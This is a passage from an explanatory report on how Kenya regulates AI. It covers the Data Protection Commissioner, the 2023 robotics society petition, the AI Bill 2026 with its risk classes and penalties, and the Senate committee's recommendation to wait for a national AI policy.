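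Kenya already has some data residency rules. Section 50 of the Act lets the Cabinet Secretary for ICT require certain processing to take place on servers in Kenya, on grounds of strategic state interest or the protection of revenue. The General Regulations apply this to purposes such as elections, civil registration, basic education and health care, but an organisation may still process the data abroad if it keeps at least one "serving copy" in a Kenyan data centre. "Enhancing" residency could mean extending the list of purposes, or no longer allowing processing abroad when a local copy is kept. The strategy does not specify which, and under Section 50 the Cabinet Secretary would decide, not the ODPC.

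In November 2026, Kassait, the outgoing Data Commissioner, described organisations that collect personal information and later feed it into AI tools to develop products. "Did they tell the data subject that the data will be repurposed?" she asked, according to allAfrica. On control, she said that talks with multinationals are "always lopsided" when a country has no platform or cloud of its own.

Her second point is partly an argument for the strategy's data centres, but it also suggests building them before imposing a strict residency rule. The drafters admit that Kenya lacks the computing power for large-scale AI, so such a rule introduced now would keep data in a country that cannot yet do much with it. It would mainly burden local start-ups that rent foreign computing power, since a large multinational could more easily afford to build or lease servers in Kenya.

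Kassait proposed digital public infrastructure that supports public services with centrally managed, anonymised information. This could serve both aims if people cannot be re-identified from the data. If the anonymisation fails, a central store exposes far more people than a single hospital's files.

She also left two reforms unfinished. Kenya has not ratified the Malabo Convention, the African Union's treaty on cybersecurity and personal data, and the ODPC needs changes in the law to pursue cases abroad through mutual legal assistance. Under the ODPC's transfer guidance, a country that has ratified Malabo counts as having appropriate safeguards, although the Data Commissioner can still examine them case by case. Kenya itself would not qualify on that basis. Neither reform is among the strategy's flagship projects, though both bear directly on the concerns it raises about foreign companies.

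Kenya's relations with Europe are one practical reason the ODPC matters to the National AI Strategy. Kenya and the European Union opened talks in 2024 on an adequacy decision, which would let personal data move from Europe to Kenya without extra safeguards. Kenyan firms that label data or run customer services for European clients would benefit. EU law requires the assessment to consider whether a country has an independent and effective data protection authority, so a weak ODPC would hurt the export industry the strategy is meant to build. Tighter data residency rules wouldn't necessarily damage Kenya's case, because they restrict data leaving Kenya and adequacy concerns data arriving from Europe. Weak control over where European data went after reaching Kenya would be a more serious problem.

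Neither the strategy nor the Act gives much to communities as groups. In *A Review of Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030*, Muchiri (2025) credits the strategy with public participation and a clear vision, but objects that it treats local communities only as generators of data, validators of systems and passive consumers. She wants it to recognise customary, communal ways of governing knowledge as well as intellectual property, and notes that exclusive rights in a compilation of African languages have already held back linguistic research. The strategy partly meets her objection by listing "participation and co-creation" among its principles and calling for AI that draws on Kenyan culture, but it doesn't give a community any say over a dataset of its own language. The ODPC can't give communities that say either, because the Act gives rights to identifiable individuals and not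 to groups. Once a developer has anonymised a collection of recorded stories, the people who told them have no claim under the Act.

### Money and progress by late 2026

The government puts the cost of the strategy at KSh 152 billion (about $1.2 billion) up to 2030, half of it for infrastructure. It is less clear whether the government has the money. CIPIT wrote in 2025 that the government had allocated the full amount. The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa’s technology hub*, a later report, describes the sum as a financing challenge that the government has not fully resolved. Thiga notes that most money for AI research in Kenya still comes from foreign governments and multinationals, which makes the second account more plausible. The ODPC's Strategic Plan 2025–2029 has a budget of about KSh 12.6 billion for all of the Office's work, including AI, roughly a twelfth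 of the strategy's cost.

Work on governance has mostly produced drafts. By August 2026, the ICT ministry had a draft national AI policy, the strategy's first governance project, open to comment. The AI Bill came from a senator rather than the ministry, before anyone had declared Kenyan AI "mature". The Kenya Bureau of Standards had published a draft code of practice for AI in April 2024, almost a year before the strategy's launch. The government also announced a project to teach AI skills to 100,000 public servants, according to CIPIT, which links the project to the strategy's aim of educating officials about ethical AI.

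The ODPC's AI Guidance Note is probably the closest thing Kenya has to the "soft regulatory framework" that the strategy calls for. Kassait said it was meant to give direction while more comprehensive regulation was still possible. The Office wrote it under its existing mandate, without waiting for the strategy to assign it the job. In Nation.Africa's *Real test lies ahead for Kenya’s new AI roadmap*, a technology consultant argues that the wider plan depends on funding that outlasts political cycles, advanced skills, and regulation firm enough to protect citizens but flexible enough to allow innovation. The ODPC already has the legal power to do some of that regulation, but the strategy commits no money or staff to help it.

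## Who would regulate AI under the proposed laws?

The AI Bill would make a new AI Commissioner the main regulator of AI in Kenya and give the ODPC one seat on an advisory committee. An earlier proposal, from 2023, would have created a professional society with regulatory powers. Neither has become law.

### The 2023 robotics and AI society

The Robotics Society of Kenya, an industry group, drafted the first proposal and asked the National Assembly to enact it. It was a petition from the group's chairperson, Fred Sagwe, although news reports often called it a bill before Parliament. The Hansard record published by Mzalendo, a parliamentary monitoring group, shows that the petition sought a "professional body" to help regulate and promote robotics and AI. The Speaker sent it to the Public Petitions Committee, where Sagwe argued that a fast-changing profession needed regulation, according to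 Mount Kenya Times' *House Committee Considers Petition*.

The group's draft, *The Kenya Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill, 2023* (2023), covers much more than the profession. It would ban social scoring and the use of facial recognition in public spaces. The society could carry out inspections, and it would develop and enforce industry standards with the ODPC and several other agencies. It would also promote a universal basic income and set up chess clubs in schools.

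Accounts differ on whether the proposal required a licence. TechCabal's *Kenya's AI and robotics bill proposes a $6,250 fine for unregistered entities* (2024) quoted a licensing clause and reported that operating without registration would carry a fine of up to KSh 1 million, up to two years in prison, or both. Techpoint Africa replied that the text contained no such fine or prison term. The group's draft has no licensing clause and offers all Kenyans free individual membership, though counties could set their own registration criteria for the industry. But that copy cites a 2025 bill, so it has been edited since 2023 and isn't conclusive evidence of what the original required.

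The reported licence drew most of the anger. AI Kenya, a data science community, called the proposal a "severe threat to innovation", and a university lecturer saw it as a way to create offices and taxes, according to TechCabal. TechCabal compared the proposal with a 2022 bill to license ICT workers, which President Uhuru Kenyatta refused to sign after complaints from the industry. IT professionals and representatives of the American Chamber of Commerce also urged MPs to reject the plan, according to WeeTracker's *Kenya's Attempt To Control AI Has Not Gone Down Well* (2024). The state science commission, NACOSTI, also warned in *Why AI and Robotics Sector Needs Smart Regulations Urgently* that the draft copied models from richer countries and could hold back innovation.

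The committee's report was due in February 2024. A petitions tracker from Kenya's National Assembly (2026) shows that the committee tabled it on 3 December 2025, 21 months late, and lists the petition as "concluded". No law followed, and a search did not find the report.

### What the AI Bill would create

By then an AI law had support in Parliament. In 2025 Marianne Kitany, a member of the National Assembly, proposed a motion calling for a comprehensive regulatory framework, according to CIPIT's *Contextualising the AI Bill 2026 within Kenya's Evolving AI Governance Ecosystem*. Senator Karen Nyamu's AI Bill followed in February 2026. The Senate's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) summarises the bill, and *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, by the law firm Oraro, reproduces its clauses with comments.

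The AI Commissioner would head an independent office with power to inspect AI systems, demand records, summon witnesses and issue enforcement notices. The recruitment process would be much like the Data Commissioner's.

| | Data Commissioner | Proposed AI Commissioner |
|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | Personal data, with or without AI | AI systems, with or without personal data |
| Term | Six years, once | Five years, renewable once |
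| Foreign firms | Covered if they process data of people in Kenya | No express rule |
| Maximum fine | KSh 5 million or 1 per cent of turnover, whichever is lower | KSh 5 million on conviction; regulations would set administrative fines |
| Compensation for victims | Yes, under Section 65 | None |

The renewable term is a weakness because a commissioner who wants a second term has a reason to please the government. The President could also remove the AI Commissioner on grounds that include incompetence, if the Cabinet Secretary for ICT recommends it. The Public Service Commission would first have to investigate, which offers some protection.

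The bill sorts AI systems into four classes of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. It bans systems of unacceptable risk, defined as those that pose "severe threats", but gives no examples. High-risk systems are those used in critical sectors such as health, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment and public administration. The AI Commissioner would classify systems, but the Cabinet Secretary, a minister, would define the classes in regulations and so have much of the control over which systems the law bans.

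A company that develops or deploys a high-risk system would have to:

- assess its risks and its effects on human rights before deployment
- make its decisions traceable and explainable
- keep records of training datasets, inputs, outputs and performance for at least five years
- comply with the Data Protection Act, including its rules on impact assessments
- protect the system against errors and cyberattacks
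- obtain explicit consent before generating or altering a person's image or voice, and label the result

Developers would file annual compliance reports, and the AI Commissioner would keep a public register of high-risk systems. Employers and AI companies would have to assess likely job losses from any system likely to affect employment, whatever its risk class.

Deploying a banned system, skipping a required risk assessment or distributing a harmful deepfake could bring a fine of up to KSh 5 million, two years in prison, or both. Breaking the disclosure rules or obstructing the regulator would carry a maximum of KSh 1 million and six months. Directors who knew of an offence and failed to exercise due diligence would also be guilty.

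Clause 35, the penalty clause, has a drafting error that could make its penalties unenforceable. It creates the offences, but its penalties apply to offences "under section 34", which only requires public bodies to obey the law. Courts read criminal statutes strictly, so a defendant could argue that the offences carry no penalty. The Senate could easily correct this by amendment.

Some press accounts describe the bill differently. HapaKenya's *A summary of the Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026) lists a separate AI Authority alongside the Commissioner. Ngugi's *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (2026) also lists the Authority and adds fines based on annual turnover. Neither the Authority nor these fines appear in the clauses that Oraro reproduces or in the Senate's digest. Ngugi assigns standards and sandboxes to the Authority, but the bill gives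 them to the AI Commissioner. The bill sets no formula for administrative fines, so regulations could perhaps base them on turnover later.

### The ODPC's place

The ODPC would hold one of ten seats on the Advisory Committee on AI, which the AI Commissioner would chair. The other members would come from the ICT ministry, NACOSTI, the county governors, the private sector and civil society, with two experts on ethics and human rights. The committee would comment on draft guidelines and regulations but could not block them. It would need to meet only four times a year, and it could meet without the ODPC because half its members would make a quorum.

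Clause 14 could give the ODPC a larger role. It would let the AI Commissioner delegate powers to any regulator established by an Act of Parliament, including the ODPC. The AI Commissioner could, for example, ask the ODPC to handle every AI complaint that involves personal data. But the AI Commissioner would decide whether to delegate and on what conditions.

The bill mentions the Data Commissioner in one other place. Clause 22 lets the "Data Commissioner" decide what else the AI office's reserve funds may cover, though the drafters presumably meant the AI Commissioner.

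### A refused loan with two regulators

If the AI Bill had already passed unchanged when the digital lender's model refused the Kisumu trader's application for a KSh 15,000 loan, both offices could have had a role at almost every stage.

1. Before launch, the lender sends its impact assessment to the ODPC. If regulations class credit scoring as high-risk, it must also assess general risks and human rights under clause 26. The bill doesn't specify whether one document can serve both purposes.
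2. When the model refuses her, the lender owes her the notice that Section 35 requires. Clause 28 of the bill adds a duty to disclose the system's purpose and limitations, how far it is automated and what the lender has done about bias.
3. She asks for a person to review the decision. The Act already gives her this right, and clause 28 repeats it by requiring a "user" of AI to provide the Act's safeguards. However, the bill defines "user" so broadly that it includes the trader herself, while the lender is mainly a "deployer".
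4. If the lender ignores her, she can complain to the ODPC under the Act, to the AI Commissioner under clause 10, or to both. Each office could investigate the same model and issue its own enforcement notice.
5. If she wants compensation, she has to rely on the Act, because the bill provides none.

The two offices could also give the lender conflicting orders. The ODPC's guidance normally requires developers to delete or anonymise training data after training, but clause 26 requires five years of records. If "records" means the data itself, as the Senate's digest suggests, the new law would probably provide a lawful basis for keeping it. If "records" means only a description of the data, the ODPC could still order the data deleted. The bill has no procedure for settling such a dispute.

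Clause 26 of the bill would require explainable decisions only from high-risk systems. Latif (2026) notes in the University of Nairobi briefing *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* that whether a particular credit model qualifies would depend on regulations that nobody has written. Most credit scoring would probably qualify because finance is on the bill's list of critical sectors, but a lender could contest this until the regulations appeared.

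### Does Kenya need a separate AI regulator?

Nyamu bases her case for a new office on gaps in existing law. *Karen Nyamu sponsors bill to regulate use of AI* (Nyarangi, 2026) reports that the bill aims to fill gaps in the Data Protection Act and the Science, Technology and Innovation Act. The memorandum attached to the bill calls for a dedicated institution to manage AI risks (EY, 2026).

The Data Protection Act does not cover some of the harm AI can cause. If a faulty AI controller that used no personal data injured workers at a bottling plant, the AI Commissioner could investigate but the ODPC could not. The AI Commissioner could also investigate if an algorithm refused credit to a small company, which the ODPC could not do because the Act protects only people. The bill's definition of "user" includes companies, although Oraro wants the text to protect them more explicitly. A specialised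 office could also hire engineers to test models, which takes different skills from judging whether a company had consent to use someone's data.

Latif welcomes the new office's independence and transparent recruitment, but objects that the bill doesn't clearly divide responsibilities between it and existing regulators. The Communications Authority, the Central Bank and the regulators of insurance and capital markets already oversee companies that use AI, and the bill doesn't specify whether the AI Commissioner would cooperate or compete with them. None of the financial regulators would have a seat on the Advisory Committee, even though Latif considers finance the most AI-intensive sector in Kenya.

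She also doubts that the office could afford its work. It would have to audit AI across the whole economy, run sandboxes, investigate complaints and teach the public about AI, on whatever money the National Assembly allocated and donors gave. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, instead gives the lead to an existing ministry and creates no separate regulator.

The bill's most significant structural gap, according to Latif, is that it has no rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other AI products are built. Most of these come from American companies, but she argues that the bill's definitions and inspection powers are written for companies with some presence in Kenya. If a Nairobi hospital used a diagnostic tool built on an American model, the legal duties would fall on the hospital and not on the company that trained the model. The ODPC could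 therefore have a clearer legal basis than the new AI regulator for handling a complaint against an overseas chatbot company, because the Data Protection Act expressly covers foreign firms.

CIPIT asks whether the AI office could sit inside an existing body such as the ODPC. That would remove the overlap in the loan example, and the ODPC already has regional offices and a complaints system. However, Parliament would have to extend the ODPC's mandate beyond personal data, and a bigger mandate without more staff would slow its existing work. Oraro proposes the smaller change of keeping both offices but defining their roles clearly. A rule sending complaints about personal data to the ODPC first would fix much of the problem.

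The Senate committee accepted written submissions until 5 May 2026, according to *AI Bill Moves to Senate Committee as Public Input Window Opens* (Ngugi, 2026). It is unclear whether the ODPC gave the Senate its view on the bill.

### The Senate committee's recommendation

The Senate's ICT committee opposed the bill in October 2026. Ngugi reports that the committee found the penalties too harsh and the compliance rules too heavy for a young industry, and feared that they would drive local developers out. The Standard's *Kenya's AI Bill explained* quotes a critic who says the bill brings penalties but does nothing to encourage innovation. This criticism is a little unfair, since the bill provides for sandboxes that give priority to projects meeting national needs.

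The committee's concern about penalties is strongest for small firms. The AI Bill's maximum fine is 25 times what the ODPC can impose on a start-up with a turnover of KSh 20 million, and the bill also allows prison sentences. A large bank would face the same maximum fine under either law. The Senate could address much of the concern by amending the bill to link fines to turnover and reserve prison for deliberate harm.

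A second reason appeared in December. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, reports that the committee wants AI legislation to wait for a national policy. This objection is harder to resolve by amending the bill. A search did not find the committee's own report, so it is unclear how much weight the committee gave to each reason.

The committee can only recommend, and the full Senate does not appear to have voted. Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), a tracker page last updated on 10 August, lists the bill at its second reading and records no vote. Whitehead's report of 4 December still refers to a recommendation, so the bill is probably still pending, though unlikely to pass. If it does not pass before the general election due in August 2027, it will lapse with the current Parliament.

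### The policy that is supposed to come first

The ICT ministry began work on a national policy on AI and emerging technologies in November 2025, according to CIPIT, three months before the AI Bill was published. A draft was open for comment by August 2026. The committee wanted to wait for the policy, which suggests that the government had not finalised it by December.

The government is pursuing both a policy and a law. In July, *Kenya's AI Policy, As the Government Sees It* (Ngugi, 2026) described the government's approach as a dedicated bill combined with tighter cybercrime law. The same month, the Cabinet set up a standing committee on AI to drive the national strategy and coordinate policy (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya's Cabinet forms AI committee, adopts outsourcing policy*).

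Waiting for the policy would let Parliament write a law to match it, whether the policy provides for a new regulator, a stronger ODPC or a ministry in charge. The National AI Strategy also put a policy before a law. Until that law passes, the gaps in existing law would remain, because a policy has no legal force of its own.

### Two other routes to change

The ODPC would remain the regulator under a draft amendment to the Data Protection Act, which would add protection from automated decisions to the Act's main list of data subjects' rights in Section 26. Section 35 already grants this protection, so the amendment would make it easier to find without changing much in substance. The amendment would do more for people if it also settled whether a decision counts as automated when an employee merely approves the computer's recommendation.

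The other route is through the courts. On 6 February 2026, thirteen days before the AI Bill was published, the High Court issued an order on an urgent petition about high-risk AI. The petitioners argued that the lack of safeguards threatens fundamental rights, including privacy and equality. An order this early normally sets a timetable or keeps things as they are until a hearing, so it should not be read as a ruling that Kenya must pass an AI law. A final judgment for the petitioners could still push the government to act sooner than the Senate committee wants.
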